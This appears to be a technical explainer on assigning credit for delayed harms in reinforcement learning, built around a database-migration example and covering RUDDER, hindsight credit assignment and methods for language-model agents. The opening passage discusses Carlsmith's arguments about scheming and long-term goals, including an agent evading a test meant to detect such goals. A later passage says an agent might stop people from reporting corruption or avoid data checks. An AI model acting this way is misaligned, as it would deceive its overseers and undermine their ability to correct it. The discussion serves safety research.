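Training on short episodes might limit how far ahead an agent plans. Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that an agent that cares only about reward within an episode of less than six months has no reason to support a takeover that would take at least six months to benefit it. If he is right, short episodes leave late harms unpenalized but also remove an incentive to cause some of them.

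An agent may learn a goal that extends beyond its episodes. Suppose engineers reward an agent for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It could learn to collect as many coins as possible in ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. If both goals lead to the same behaviour in training, the rewards can't determine which one the agent learns.

Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect the longer-term goal. Goals don't come with time limits by default, and an agent that has five minutes to solve a maths problem may still "care" whether somebody solves it later. The agent may also measure time in tokens or simulated steps, so a time limit learned in training may not correspond to any particular number of hours in the world. A system with a jumble of short-term tendencies might also settle on a long-term goal if it reflects on what those tendencies have in common.

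But training never directly rewards effects beyond the episode, and it penalises an agent that gives up reward to pursue them. If the maths agent spent its five minutes writing a letter urging future generations to solve the problem, it would score badly. Engineers can test for this by offering the gold-coin agent more coins later in exchange for fewer now, and penalising it for accepting. Carlsmith thinks this could work early in training. Later, an agent that understands the test might refuse the offer to keep its long-term goal.

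He concludes that training for long-term goals makes an agent more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, whether engineers use long episodes or short episodes designed to encourage long-term planning. Shah puts more weight on episode length. By default, he expects an agent trained for a week to learn to get a high score by the end of the week, by cheating if necessary. He accepts that deception learned on short tasks could generalise to longer ones, but he doesn't think anyone has shown that this is likely.

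A reader of Carlsmith's section objected that the "incentivized episode" is a confused concept, so some of his conclusions about long-term goals don't follow. The reader allowed that the correction might be small, perhaps a change from ruling something out by definition to expecting it to be rare. Carlsmith concedes that the episode's boundary is hard to define, because a supervisor who predicts later consequences perfectly can produce the same training updates as one who waits to see them.

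The disagreement is mainly about how neural networks generalise when several goals earn the same reward. Neither Carlsmith nor Shah offers an experiment that varies episode length and measures how far into the future the resulting goals extend. That experiment would be more informative than further argument about which goal is more natural. For now, short episodes are some evidence that an agent has short-term goals, but they don't guarantee it.

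### Penalising an old action

Suppose the company discovers the corruption six months later and wants to train on it. The agent has changed in the meantime, so engineers have to find the old action in their logs and correct for the change. The usual correction multiplies the update by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one:

ρ = π_new(Aₜ | Sₜ) / π_old(Aₜ | Sₜ)

This requires a record of what the agent observed, what it did and how likely it was to do it.

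Say the agent used each method half the time when it carried out the migrations, and now uses the quick method 90% of the time because no penalties arrived. Each logged quick migration gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each careful one gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weights average 1, so the log now represents the new policy's choices correctly. But uneven weights make the estimate noisier. The average squared weight is

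0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64

As a rule of thumb, the engineers need 1.64 times as many logged migrations as fresh ones for the same precision.

That is manageable for one decision. If later decisions also affect the harm, the weights for all of them have to be multiplied together, and the average squared weight grows exponentially. The following figures are for independent choices between two actions that the old policy took equally often:

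| New probability of one action | 10 decisions | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.1 | 2.7 | about 21,000 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 50 | about 10¹⁷ |
| 90% | 141 | about 3 × 10²¹ | about 10²¹⁵ |

With a shift of only five percentage points, 21,000 logged runs of 1,000 decisions provide about as much information as one fresh run. The engineers in the database example can avoid this problem because the later steps don't affect the corruption. They need only the weight for the migration. To do the same in general, they would have to know which decisions affected the harm.

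Rare actions make the estimate unreliable even with a single decision. If the old agent used the quick method 1% of the time and the new one uses it 90% of the time, each quick migration in the log has a weight of 90. A log of 1,000 migrations would contain about ten quick ones, with perhaps three cases of corruption, and the whole estimate would depend on them. If the old agent never used the quick method, the log contains no evidence about it.

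Many algorithms, including the one Liu and colleagues use, clip the ratio to keep updates small. These algorithms take the lower of two values: the advantage times ρ, and the advantage times ρ limited to a narrow range around 1. If ρ is 1.8 and the limit is 1.2, clipping removes the push toward the quick method from the 70% of quick migrations that went well, but keeps the full penalty for the 30% that went badly. With the original policy's advantages, the average push against the quick method is about twice as strong as it should be. The error favors caution here, but it would also discourage a useful action that occasionally goes wrong. Clipping is meant for data from a slightly older policy, and it doesn't make a six-month-old log equivalent to fresh data.

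Taylor and Taylor report that their training normally tolerates data up to eight policy updates old, and that data from runs lasting weeks could pass this limit before the runs finish. An agent updated every hour would go through more than 4,000 updates in six months. Taylor and Taylor suggest training on a critic's estimate before the run ends, which keeps the data fresh but makes the result depend on the critic's errors.

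Late corrections may also change what the agent learns to want. *Scheming AIs* warns that editing an episode's rewards afterward can inadvertently extend the episode, because an agent that cares about its recorded score would have a reason to protect the record for as long as anyone might change it. A penalty six months later could encourage the database agent to run migrations carefully, but also to stop people from reporting the corruption.

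## Why do standard learning rules struggle with long delays, and what does moving the penalty back achieve?

Suppose the corruption appears before the episode ends and engineers set γ = 1, so the penalty of 100 keeps its full weight. The agent still has to learn that the migration caused the penalty. The two standard ways of estimating action values, Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning, can both learn this eventually, but they need more experience as the delay grows.

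### Monte Carlo learning

A Monte Carlo method waits until the episode ends, adds up the rewards that followed each action, and averages these totals over many episodes. The estimates have no systematic error, or bias, but each total, like the return in REINFORCE, also includes rewards that the migration didn't affect.

Suppose the agent's unrelated work adds a random amount to the reward at every step, with a standard deviation of 5. The true gap between the quick and careful methods is 23 points. Without the unrelated work, about 20 migrations by each method would put the measured gap two standard errors above zero. With 1,000 steps of unrelated work between a migration and its harm, it would take about 400 migrations by each method, and with 10,000 steps about 3,800.

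Policy-gradient training has the same difficulty. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) divides the strength of the learning signal for an early action by its noise. When unrelated rewards in the middle of an episode vary a lot, this ratio is inversely proportional to their variance.

A longer delay also spreads noise to more estimates. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) shows that a chance event late in an episode adds variance to the value of every earlier state that can lead to it. If each state has c possible predecessors on average, the number of affected states at first grows faster than cᵏ, where k is the number of steps back. With c = 2, that is more than 1,000 states after 10 steps and more than a million after 20. The growth becomes linear once the noise reaches nearly every state the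 agent could have been in. In a small grid world with delays of 5 to 30 steps, the number of high-variance estimates grew exponentially.

### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, the kind of update that critics usually use, does not wait for the end. After each step, it moves the estimate for the last action a fraction α of the way towards the next reward plus the estimate for the next action:

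q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γq(Sₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) − q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

The term in brackets is the TD error. It uses one estimate in place of all later rewards, so unrelated rewards no longer accumulate in the total. But this estimate starts out wrong, and corrections move back only one step per episode. The first penalty changes the estimate for the step just before the corruption, the next episode changes the estimate for the step before that, and so on back to the migration.

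Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that if all estimates start at zero and the only reward comes at the end, the estimate i steps before the reward cannot change before episode i. Its first change is αⁱ⁺¹ times the reward. With α = 0.1 and a delay of 100 steps, the first change to the migration's value is 10⁻⁹⁹ points. They conclude that the number of updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the delay.

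How bad this is depends on the learning rate. If the agent passes through the same states every time and α stays at 0.1, later updates build on earlier ones, and half the penalty reaches the migration after about 1,000 episodes. The number of episodes needed is then proportional to the delay. But if α shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of updates, the number of episodes needed grows roughly as eᴰ, where D is the delay in steps. A delay of 10 steps takes about 22,000 episodes, and one of 30 steps takes about 10 trillion. Varied routes slow learning further, because a correction can move back only when the agent returns to a state that leads to an already corrected one.

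Eligibility traces let one TD error update many earlier estimates at once. Each action gets a trace of 1 when the agent takes it, and the algorithm multiplies that trace by γλ at every later step, where λ is between 0 and 1. Each TD error changes every estimate in proportion to its trace. Setting λ = 0 gives the one-step rule above, while λ = 1 behaves much like Monte Carlo.

With λ below 1, traces give recent actions the most weight. If λ = 0.9, γ = 1 and corruption appears 100 steps after the migration, the routine report that the agent ran one step before the discovery gets an update more than 30,000 times as large as the migration does. Unlike discounting, this weighting doesn't change the values that the estimates converge to, provided the states record which method the agent used. The estimates eventually attribute the penalty to the migration instead of the report, but this can take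 a very large number of episodes.

### Paying the agent for changes in the forecast

RUDDER, the algorithm that Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose, removes the delay from the rewards before the agent learns from them. It trains a second network to predict the return of the whole episode from everything that has happened so far. The agent then receives, at each step, the change in that prediction:

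new reward at step t = ĝₜ − ĝₜ₋₁

where ĝₜ is the prediction after step t. These payments replace the original rewards.

In the database example, an agent that uses each method half the time has an average return of −8.5, so an accurate prediction starts at that value. As soon as the agent chooses the quick method, the prediction falls to −20, and the agent receives the 11.5-point drop as a penalty. When the state of the data becomes known D steps later, the prediction changes again to match the agent's actual return.

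| Method | Prediction before the choice | Prediction after the choice | Payment at the decision | Later payment if data is corrupted | Later payment if data is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | −8.5 | −20 | −11.5 | −70 | +30 |
| Careful | −8.5 | 3 | +11.5 | −95 | +5 |

The later rewards average zero for both methods. For the quick method, a 30% chance of −70 and a 70% chance of +30 cancel exactly. The reward at the decision therefore equals the action's whole advantage, and the agent can learn it by averaging that immediate reward alone.

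Moving the penalty back also stops discounting from changing which method looks better. At γ = 0.99 and a delay of 1,000 steps, the original rewards made the quick method look about 2 points better. With the new rewards, it is 23 points worse at any γ, because the later rewards, which discounting shrinks, average zero. The prediction must be of the undiscounted return.

The prediction doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose the network attributes only a fraction f of the 25-point difference in expected corruption penalties to the choice of method, and discounting eliminates the rest. The quick method then looks better by 2 − 25f points, so the agent still learns to prefer the careful one if f is above 8%.

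### What the theorem guarantees

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that moving rewards this way leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Their proof assumes that γ = 1, that every episode ends, and that the environment responds to actions as before. The moved rewards in each episode must also add up to the original return, so when the prediction is wrong, RUDDER adds a final reward to make up the difference. A bad prediction therefore slows learning without changing which policy is best.

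The guarantee doesn't cover whether training will find that policy. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that this is hard to prove, since learning can settle on a policy that is only locally optimal. A redistribution is also accurate only for the agent's current behaviour. Once the agent uses the careful method 90% of the time, the starting prediction should be 0.7 and the reward for choosing the quick method −20.7. The network therefore has to keep adjusting its predictions as the agent learns.

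RUDDER keeps the same optimal policies, so it also keeps any flaw in the original rewards. If no penalty for corruption ever arrives, an accurate prediction starts at 9 and rises to 10 when the agent chooses the quick method, so RUDDER gives the agent a reward of 1 for that choice. If the agent can decide whether anyone checks the data, and unnoticed corruption carries no penalty, the agent has as much incentive to avoid the check as before.

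A network can also predict the return accurately without moving the penalty back to the migration. The corrupted data is visible by the end of the episode, so the network could base its prediction on that data alone. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". They try to prevent it by giving the network the differences between successive states instead of the states themselves. A change that happened during the migration then appears in the input only once, and the network has to store it in memory to predict the return. In the version for Atari games, they also train the network to predict the return at every step, not just the last.

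### How well does RUDDER work?

One of the tests resembles the database problem. In The Choice, the agent's first action decides whether it gets a bonus, and everything afterwards is chance. All rewards arrive together at the end. Arjona-Medina and colleagues counted the episodes that three methods took to learn the better first action, averaged over 100 trials:

| Delay (steps) | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | TD with eligibility traces |
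|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly depends on the delay. These figures don't show the exponential advantage over TD that the paper describes, however. When the delay becomes 3.5 times as long, TD takes about 6 times as many episodes and Monte Carlo about 5 times as many. In a second task, Trace-Back, doubling the delay from 10 to 20 steps roughly quadrupled the learning time for TD with traces, from 44,000 episodes to 187,000, while RUDDER needed about 1,100 at either delay. RUDDER's practical advantage is still very large, although these are tiny problems with delays of at most about 50 steps.

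Results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and got higher final scores in 29 games and lower or equal ones in the rest. Scores rose in all four games they picked out as having delayed rewards. The score in Bowling, where points come more than 200 frames after the throw, rose from 56 to 192. Solaris went from 616 to 1,827, Seaquest from 1,616 to 4,770 and Venture from 820 to 1,350.

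Skiing, which was not among the four, is probably the Atari game that most resembles a late harm, because the penalties for missed gates arrive only at the end of the run. RUDDER made no difference there. One possible reason is that the prediction network trained on pieces of 512 steps and used the critic's estimate for what came after each piece. In Hero, the score fell by more than half, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute to false rewards from the network. In safety training, a false penalty could teach an agent to avoid a harmless action.

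Later work has tried to make the division of credit more reliable in long episodes. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, argue that RUDDER's design focuses on predicting the return, with too little regard for how the return is divided among steps. They cut each episode in two at a random point and train a network so that its scores for the two parts add up to the whole return. The reward for a step is the average amount by which including that step changes the score. They report faster learning and better results than earlier methods of this kind on simulated robots and mazes.

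### Sending value back to a memory

Hung and colleagues at DeepMind built an agent that stores a compressed record of every step and looks up old records when it needs them to predict future reward. Their algorithm, temporal value transport, treats a strong lookup as evidence that the step where the agent stored the record is connected to the current one. It then adds a share of the future reward that the agent predicts just after the lookup to the reward at the earlier step.

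Suppose the database agent opens the migrated data 1,000 steps later, looks up its record of the migration, and correctly predicts a future reward of −30 after the quick method or −5 after the careful one. If it looks up only that record, and the share moved back is 0.9 as in the experiments, the algorithm adds −27 to the migration's reward for the quick method or −4.5 for the careful one. This makes the quick method worth −17 at the time of the decision and the careful one 3.5. Neither the 1,000 steps in between nor their unrelated rewards affect the calculation.

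The algorithm does not check whether the recorded action caused the later reward. It also sends back all the predicted future reward, including reward from work unrelated to the migration. RUDDER's guarantee does not apply, because these additions change the total reward for an episode. Hung and colleagues call the method heuristic and found that, on one control task, an agent using it did slightly worse than the same agent without it.

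However, the agent with value transport learned across delays that the other agents Hung and colleagues tested could not handle. In Key-to-Door, the agent has five seconds to pick up a key, which earns no points. It then spends 30 seconds (450 steps at 15 steps per second) collecting apples for 5 points each, and finally reaches a door that opens only with the key and leads to 10 points. Only the agent with value transport learned to pick up the key reliably. When the researchers made the apple rewards less variable, an ordinary agent with γ = 1 could learn the task too, so the difficulty came more from noise in the rewards during the delay than from the delay's length.

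The same method worked after a 60-second (900-step) delay in a task where the agent had to look for a coloured square and recognise it later. Another task, Two Negative Keys, had only late penalties. The agent later lost 1 point if it had picked up a red key, 10 if it had picked up a blue key, and 20 if it had picked up neither. The agent also learned to solve this task, which suggests that the method can teach an agent to prevent a distant loss as well as pursue a distant gain.

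### Learning what each past state contributed

Value transport needs the agent to look up the right record at the right time. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, instead fit a model that explains each reward from the current state and all the earlier ones:

predicted rₜ = b(sₜ) + g(sₜ) × [c(s₀) + c(s₁) + … + c(sₜ₋₁)]

Here b(sₜ) is the part that the current state explains, and c(sₖ) is the contribution of an earlier state. The gate g(sₜ), between 0 and 1, determines whether earlier states matter at this point. After fitting the model, the algorithm adds a multiple of c(s), the synthetic return, to the agent's reward whenever the agent enters state s. Since c depends only on the earlier state, the agent receives it without waiting for the outcome.

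Suppose an audit of the database comes 1,000 steps after the migration, and nothing reveals its result beforehand. For an agent that uses both methods equally, the average penalty at the audit is 17.5. A model that fits the data well would have b = −17.5 and g = 1 at the audit, with c = −12.5 for the state after a quick migration and c = +12.5 for the state after a careful one. Adding b and c gives −30 for the quick method and −5 for the careful one, which match the actual penalties. Adding c to the immediate rewards of 10 and 8 gives −2.5 for the quick method and 20.5 for the careful one, so the full 23-point gap appears immediately.

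If the agent could already see corrupted data when the penalty arrived, b alone could predict the penalty and none of it would be attributed to the migration, which is the explaining-away problem again. Raposo and colleagues also keep the original reward in most of their experiments, so with γ = 1 the agent would be penalized twice for the corruption, once at the migration and once at the audit.

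They tested the method by adding it to IMPALA, a standard reinforcement-learning agent:

- In a chain of states, the agent had to visit one particular state to earn a reward after its tenth step. Raposo and colleagues set the discount factor to zero just before the reward, so ordinary learning could not pass anything back. The agent with synthetic returns solved the task and plain IMPALA failed.
- In a version of the game Catch, the agent tried to catch 20 balls and got its whole score at the end. With synthetic returns it reached 20 out of 20 after 60 million steps, while plain IMPALA averaged 13 after 200 million.
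- In a smaller Key-to-Door, with 60 steps of apple collecting in the middle, only the agent with synthetic returns learned to collect the key consistently. It also learned a version in which every outcome at the door was a penalty.
- In Atari Skiing, it reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps. The best earlier result, from a system called Agent57, took 43.5 billion.

The Skiing result is impressive given that RUDDER had made no progress on the game, but it compares the best run of each system. Raposo and colleagues report that other runs varied widely and that the method was sensitive to its settings. The model also assumes that past states matter at only one later point, whereas a corrupted database might cause trouble many times.

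### What the training data must contain

All three methods learn from past outcomes. RUDDER's network needs episodes with their final returns, value transport needs a learned prediction of the penalty, and synthetic returns need an actual penalty to explain. If corruption followed one quick migration in 10,000, a training set of 1,000 would probably contain no case of it, and none of the methods would have a penalty to move back. Penalising the agent for a harm that has never appeared in the data requires a forecast from another source.

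RUDDER does make better use of the rare cases that occur. It stores episodes whose returns were unusually high or low, or whose returns its network predicted badly, and trains on them repeatedly, so one episode with a corrupted database could influence many updates. But repeating bad cases more often than ordinary ones may make the network overestimate how common they are.

The penalty and the migration must also belong to one recorded sequence. In the experiments, the agents' memories cover a single episode and are emptied before the next. If corruption appears six months after a migration, engineers would have to trace it to the old record, add the outcome to the end of that record and train on the extended version. In principle, the length of the gap then wouldn't matter, since the chain experiment worked with a discount factor of zero between action and reward.

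Even a complete record may not show what caused the harm. Suppose the agent always deletes the old backup before a quick migration and never before a careful one. A model of synthetic returns can fit the data equally well by attributing the harm to the deletion, the migration or a mixture of the two, and Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish these explanations. RUDDER would place the penalty at the deletion, because that is when the predicted return falls. This is correct for an agent that always does a quick migration afterwards, but it would not show whether deleting the backup did any harm. Hindsight credit assignment, which uses the hindsight distribution, is one attempt to address this problem.

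## How does hindsight separate the actions that caused a harm from those that did not?

Moving a penalty back to an earlier step doesn't establish that the action taken there did any harm. Once the corruption is discovered, hindsight credit assignment estimates how likely it is that the agent had used the quick method, and compares this with how often the agent normally uses it. If the corruption makes the quick method more likely in retrospect, that method gets extra blame. Another action gets none if knowing about the corruption doesn't change the estimated probability that the agent took it.

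### The hindsight ratio

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, turned this comparison into an exact formula. Suppose the agent starts in state x and reaches state y after k steps. The hindsight distribution is the probability that its first action was a, given that y followed:

hₖ(a | x, y) = P(A₀ = a | X₀ = x, Xₖ = y)

The policy π(a | x) gives the probability of the same action before anyone knows the outcome. The probability that the agent takes a and later reaches y is π(a | x) × P(y | x, a), and it is also P(y | x) × hₖ(a | x, y). Setting the two equal and rearranging gives a form of Bayes' rule:

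hₖ(a | x, y) / π(a | x) = P(y | x, a) / P(y | x)

The right-hand side is the probability of y if the agent takes action a, divided by the probability of y if the agent follows its usual policy. This ratio is above 1 if a makes y more likely, below 1 if a makes y less likely, and 1 if a does not change its probability.

An ordinary action value adds up later rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching them after action a. Harutyunyan and colleagues replace that probability with the ratio times the probability under the usual policy:

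q(x, a) = r(x, a) + E[Σ γᵏ × (hₖ(a | x, Xₖ) / π(a | x)) × Rₖ]

Here r(x, a) is the average immediate reward, and the sum starts at k = 1. The average E covers every episode from x, including those in which the agent took an action other than a.

In the database example, an agent that uses each method half the time corrupts 17.5% of databases, so its average corruption penalty is 17.5 points. With γ = 1, the formula gives:

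| Method | Probability beforehand (π) | Probability given corruption (h) | Ratio | Expected corruption penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.5 | 0.15 / 0.175 = 0.857 | 1.71 | 1.71 × −17.5 = −30 |
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.025 / 0.175 = 0.143 | 0.29 | 0.29 × −17.5 = −5 |

Adding the immediate rewards of 10 and 8 gives the correct values of −20 and 3.

The agent also ran a routine report just before the corruption came to light. If it runs this report half the time whatever the state of the data, then h = π = 0.5 and the ratio is 1. For advantages, the formula multiplies each later reward by the ratio minus 1, so the report gets no blame. The quick method gets 0.71 × −17.5 = −12.5, plus 1 point because its immediate reward is above average. The total of −11.5 matches the advantage from an exact calculation. The result does not depend on how long before the harm each action happened, whereas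 eligibility traces gave the report far more blame than the migration.

Each episode also updates the estimates for both methods, whichever one the agent used. The estimates are 10 for the quick method and 8 for the careful one if the data is sound, and −161 and −21 if it is corrupted. A lucky quick migration therefore favours the quick method by only 2 points, the difference in immediate reward. With an exact ratio, about 22 migrations in total would put the 23-point gap two standard errors above zero, however much unrelated work came in between. Monte Carlo learning needed about 400 migrations by each method with 1,000 steps of such work. In practice, the agent would need more than 22 because it has to learn the ratio from the same incidents.

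### Learning the ratio

A neural network can learn h by predicting the agent's action from the earlier and later states. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that this is easier than predicting future states, because there are usually far fewer actions than states.

One test of hindsight credit assignment closely resembles a late harm. The agent's first action decides whether it ends in a good or bad final state, and all the states in between look the same. An algorithm that relied on a critic's estimates in the middle of the chain could not learn the task. Monte Carlo learning could learn it, but its performance fell as the researchers added noise to the rewards along the way. Hindsight credit assignment performed best under this noise. These were very small problems, with chains of around five steps.

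The method did not carry over easily to larger problems. In *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) found that a direct implementation learned almost nothing on Atari games. One cause they identified is especially relevant to harm because it arises when returns are negative. Until the network has learned something useful about outcomes, its guess h about which action was taken is the same whatever happened. Positive returns then pull the policy towards h, and negative returns push it away until the agent always takes the action to which h gives the lowest probability.

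Suppose the untrained network gives the quick method a probability of 0.4 and the careful one 0.6, whether or not the data is corrupted. The average return is −8.5, so training pushes the agent towards the quick method. If the two probabilities were swapped, training would push it towards the careful one. The network's initial bias determines the direction, regardless of which method does more damage.

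Alipov and colleagues replaced each reward with the critic's one-step error, which averages about zero, and made the network start from the agent's own policy, so that every ratio begins near 1. With these changes, hindsight credit beat a standard actor-critic algorithm on many Atari games where credit assignment is difficult and the network could estimate h accurately. An agent trained mainly on penalties would need a similar correction.

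### Which outcome should the algorithm look back from?

Detailed records can make hindsight credit worse. Suppose the migrated database contains a log of every command the agent ran. The corrupted state then reveals every earlier action, so h is 1 for each action the agent took and 0 for each one it didn't. If the agent ran the routine report, the report's ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, which doubles its penalty.

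Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) prove in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that when every sequence of actions leads to a different state, hindsight credit becomes identical to REINFORCE and no longer protects against noise. They point out that environments come close to meeting this condition when they are partly hidden or when the agent observes them through images or continuous measurements.

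Their method, counterfactual contribution analysis, looks back from the rewarding outcome u instead of the whole state. It measures an action's contribution as

w(x, a, u) = P(a | x, u) / π(a | x) − 1

For a corruption penalty, w is 0.71 for the quick method, −0.71 for the careful one and 0 for the report, even if all three appear in the log. The updates are correct on average as long as u contains everything needed to predict the reward. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified case with one decision and one final reward, the updates get noisier as u includes more extra detail, with the least noise when u is just the reward and the most for REINFORCE. On a version of the Key-to-Door task, their method kept performing well as the distance between the key and the door grew, while the original hindsight method got worse.

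Looking back from the reward alone can misplace blame when different events carry the same penalty. Suppose 20% of databases also have an unrelated outage, which carries a penalty of 100 points too and never coincides with corruption. Given a penalty of 100, the quick method then has a ratio of 0.50/0.375 = 1.33, so it is assigned some blame for every outage. The misplaced blame averages out in training, but it would mislead anyone trying to explain a particular incident. Meulemans and colleagues recommend describing the object or event behind the reward in such cases.

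Harutyunyan and colleagues also proposed looking back from the total return. Their proof requires that every action could have produced every possible return. The database example doesn't meet this condition, because only a quick migration can return −90. The formula then gives advantages of −10 for the quick method and +1.5 for the careful one, when the true values are −11.5 and +11.5. The signs are right, but the careful method gets far too little credit.

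### Separating skill from luck

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) corrects for luck by changing the baseline that the algorithm subtracts from each return. In the paper's example, Alice plays football badly with strangers, and her team wins because her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent. Ordinary policy-gradient training would reinforce everything Alice did. If the baseline accounts for Megan's skill, which became clear only during the game, it already predicts a win, so Alice's actions earn almost no credit.

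Suppose half of all databases are fragile, and the agent cannot tell which. The corruption rates below average to the familiar 30% and 5%:

| Database | Corruption with quick method | Corruption with careful method | Average return if the agent uses each half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 59% | 10% | −25.5 |
| Robust | 1% | 0% | 8.5 |

A quick migration that goes well has a return of 10. Compared with the ordinary average of −8.5, that counts 18.5 points in favour of the quick method. If engineers learn afterwards that the database was robust, they can compare the 10 with 8.5 instead, and it counts only 1.5 points in favour.

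The information in the baseline must be independent of the agent's action. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the updates are then still correct on average, and that the advantage estimates are no noisier than before. The baseline can therefore include whether the database was fragile, but not whether the data ended up corrupted, because the migration method affects that. If it did include the corruption, the harm would be counted as bad luck. The baseline would be about −90.3 for corrupted databases and 8.8 for sound ones, so a quick migration that corrupted the data, which returns −90, would count slightly in the quick method's favour. On average the quick method would come out 0.9 points above the baseline and the careful one 0.9 points below it, so training would favour the more harmful method.

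Mesnard and colleagues train the network that extracts hindsight information so that its output contains no information about the action. For late harms, how well this constraint holds affects safety as well as efficiency, because any information about the action that leaks into the baseline cancels part of the penalty.

### Dividing the blame between several actions

Sometimes a harm needs two actions together. Suppose the data is lost only if the agent both uses the quick method and deletes the old backup. Undoing either action would have prevented the whole loss of 100. If we blame each action for the loss that undoing it would have prevented, the agent receives 200 points of blame for a loss of 100.

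The Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint result, avoids this double counting. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, apply it to the actions in a recorded episode. They replace some of the actions with those of a reference policy, keep chance events as they were wherever the situation is unchanged, and compare the resulting return with the actual one. An action's credit is the change in return from replacing it, averaged over every possible order of replacing the actions.

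In the backup example, suppose the reference policy migrates carefully and keeps the backup. Replacing the quick method first avoids the whole 100-point loss, so replacing the deletion afterwards makes no further difference. In the other order, replacing the deletion avoids the whole loss. Averaged over the two orders, each action gets half of the blame, −50.

Li and colleagues prove that redistributing rewards in this way leaves the best policy unchanged. An action that has no effect on the result gets zero credit. They built a small test in which a "skill" branch rewards a correct final choice and a "luck" branch gives a reward based on a coin flip. Of the methods they compared, only theirs both gave a winning first move more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch and gave the final move no credit on the luck branch. In three small benchmark environments, it learned faster than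 earlier methods, some of which never solved the task. The method has to simulate what would have followed the replaced actions, which is much harder for a company's database than for a grid of numbers.

### When the record leaves out a common cause

All the hindsight ratios above rely on the state x including whatever influenced the agent's choice. If it doesn't, the action can appear to have caused the harm because something else affected both the choice and the outcome.

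Suppose the agent now gets a warning when a database is fragile, and it uses the careful method on 95% of the fragile databases and the quick method on 95% of the robust ones. The log given to the credit model omits these warnings. At the corruption rates above, careful migrations corrupt 9.5% of databases and quick ones 3.9%, because the careful method is used on nearly all the fragile databases. The hindsight ratio is 1.42 for the careful method and 0.58 for the quick one. Training on these ratios would teach the agent to give up the careful method, even though it is safer for every kind of database.

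With the warning in the record, the ratios for fragile databases are 4.74 for the quick method and 0.80 for the careful one, so the quick method correctly gets the blame. Giving the credit model everything the agent saw solves the problem in this case. Zhang's proof showed that more logs don't help if none of them records the common cause. He classifies a critic's or a judge's scores as predictions or proxies, not measurements of causes, unless researchers check them against real interventions.

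Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, use intervention to test the decisions of an agent that answers questions by searching and reading passages. They restore the agent's tools to their state at a saved decision point, run both the chosen action and an alternative, and let the same model finish each branch. The difference in final score is a noisy measurement of the decision's value.

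Two extra runs for every action would cost too much, so a second model predicts the credit and replays check a random sample. If d is the predicted credit, D is the replayed difference and q is the probability of a check, a checked action receives

d + (D − d)/q

and an unchecked action receives d. Suppose the model predicts −10 for choosing the quick method, the true difference is −23, and the engineers check one migration in five. A checked migration gets −10 + 5 × (−13) = −75 and the other four get −10 each, so the average is exactly −23. Rare checks make the corrections large and erratic, which is the price of running fewer replays.

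Meng and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the agent also found all the supporting evidence. Their agent succeeded on 56.7% of questions in HotpotQA and 36.8% in MuSiQue, two question-answering benchmarks. This was about 4 points better than a baseline that had the same access to replays but used them less carefully. The approach suits tasks that finish within minutes, because both branches have to run until any harm would appear.

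### Hindsight for language-model agents

A language model's action can be any piece of text, so a network can't list every possible action and estimate h for each. Three algorithms from 2026 get round this in different ways. They share two tests: ALFWorld, in which an agent carries out household tasks through text, and WebShop, in which it finds and buys products on a simulated site.

- HCAPO, by Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, puts the successful outcome into the model's prompt and measures how probable the model then finds each action it took. In place of the original probability π, it divides by the average hindsight score across the run.
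- RELACE, by Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, scores each action twice, with and without the outcome in the prompt, and uses the ratio. It then compares actions that different runs took from the same observed state.
- GraphHCA, by Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, needs no extra scoring by the model. If every action leads to a fixed next state, the hindsight ratio for success equals the probability of success from the next state divided by the probability from the current one. Zhu and colleagues estimate both by merging many runs into one graph of states.

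If GraphHCA's assumption fails, its formula can assign credit for luck. When chance decides during the migration whether the data is corrupted, the next state already contains the result, so the algorithm would assign the same blame to a careful migration that went wrong as to a quick one.

Chakrabarti and Indurthi report the following success rates, in per cent, for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. GiGPO, an earlier method, credits individual steps by comparing runs that passed through the same state.

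| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | WebShop, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 | 71.4 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO | 90.9 | 73.8 | 94.3 | 78.4 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 68.5 | 91.4 | 73.8 |
| RELACE | 96.4 | 79.4 | 97.7 | 82.3 |

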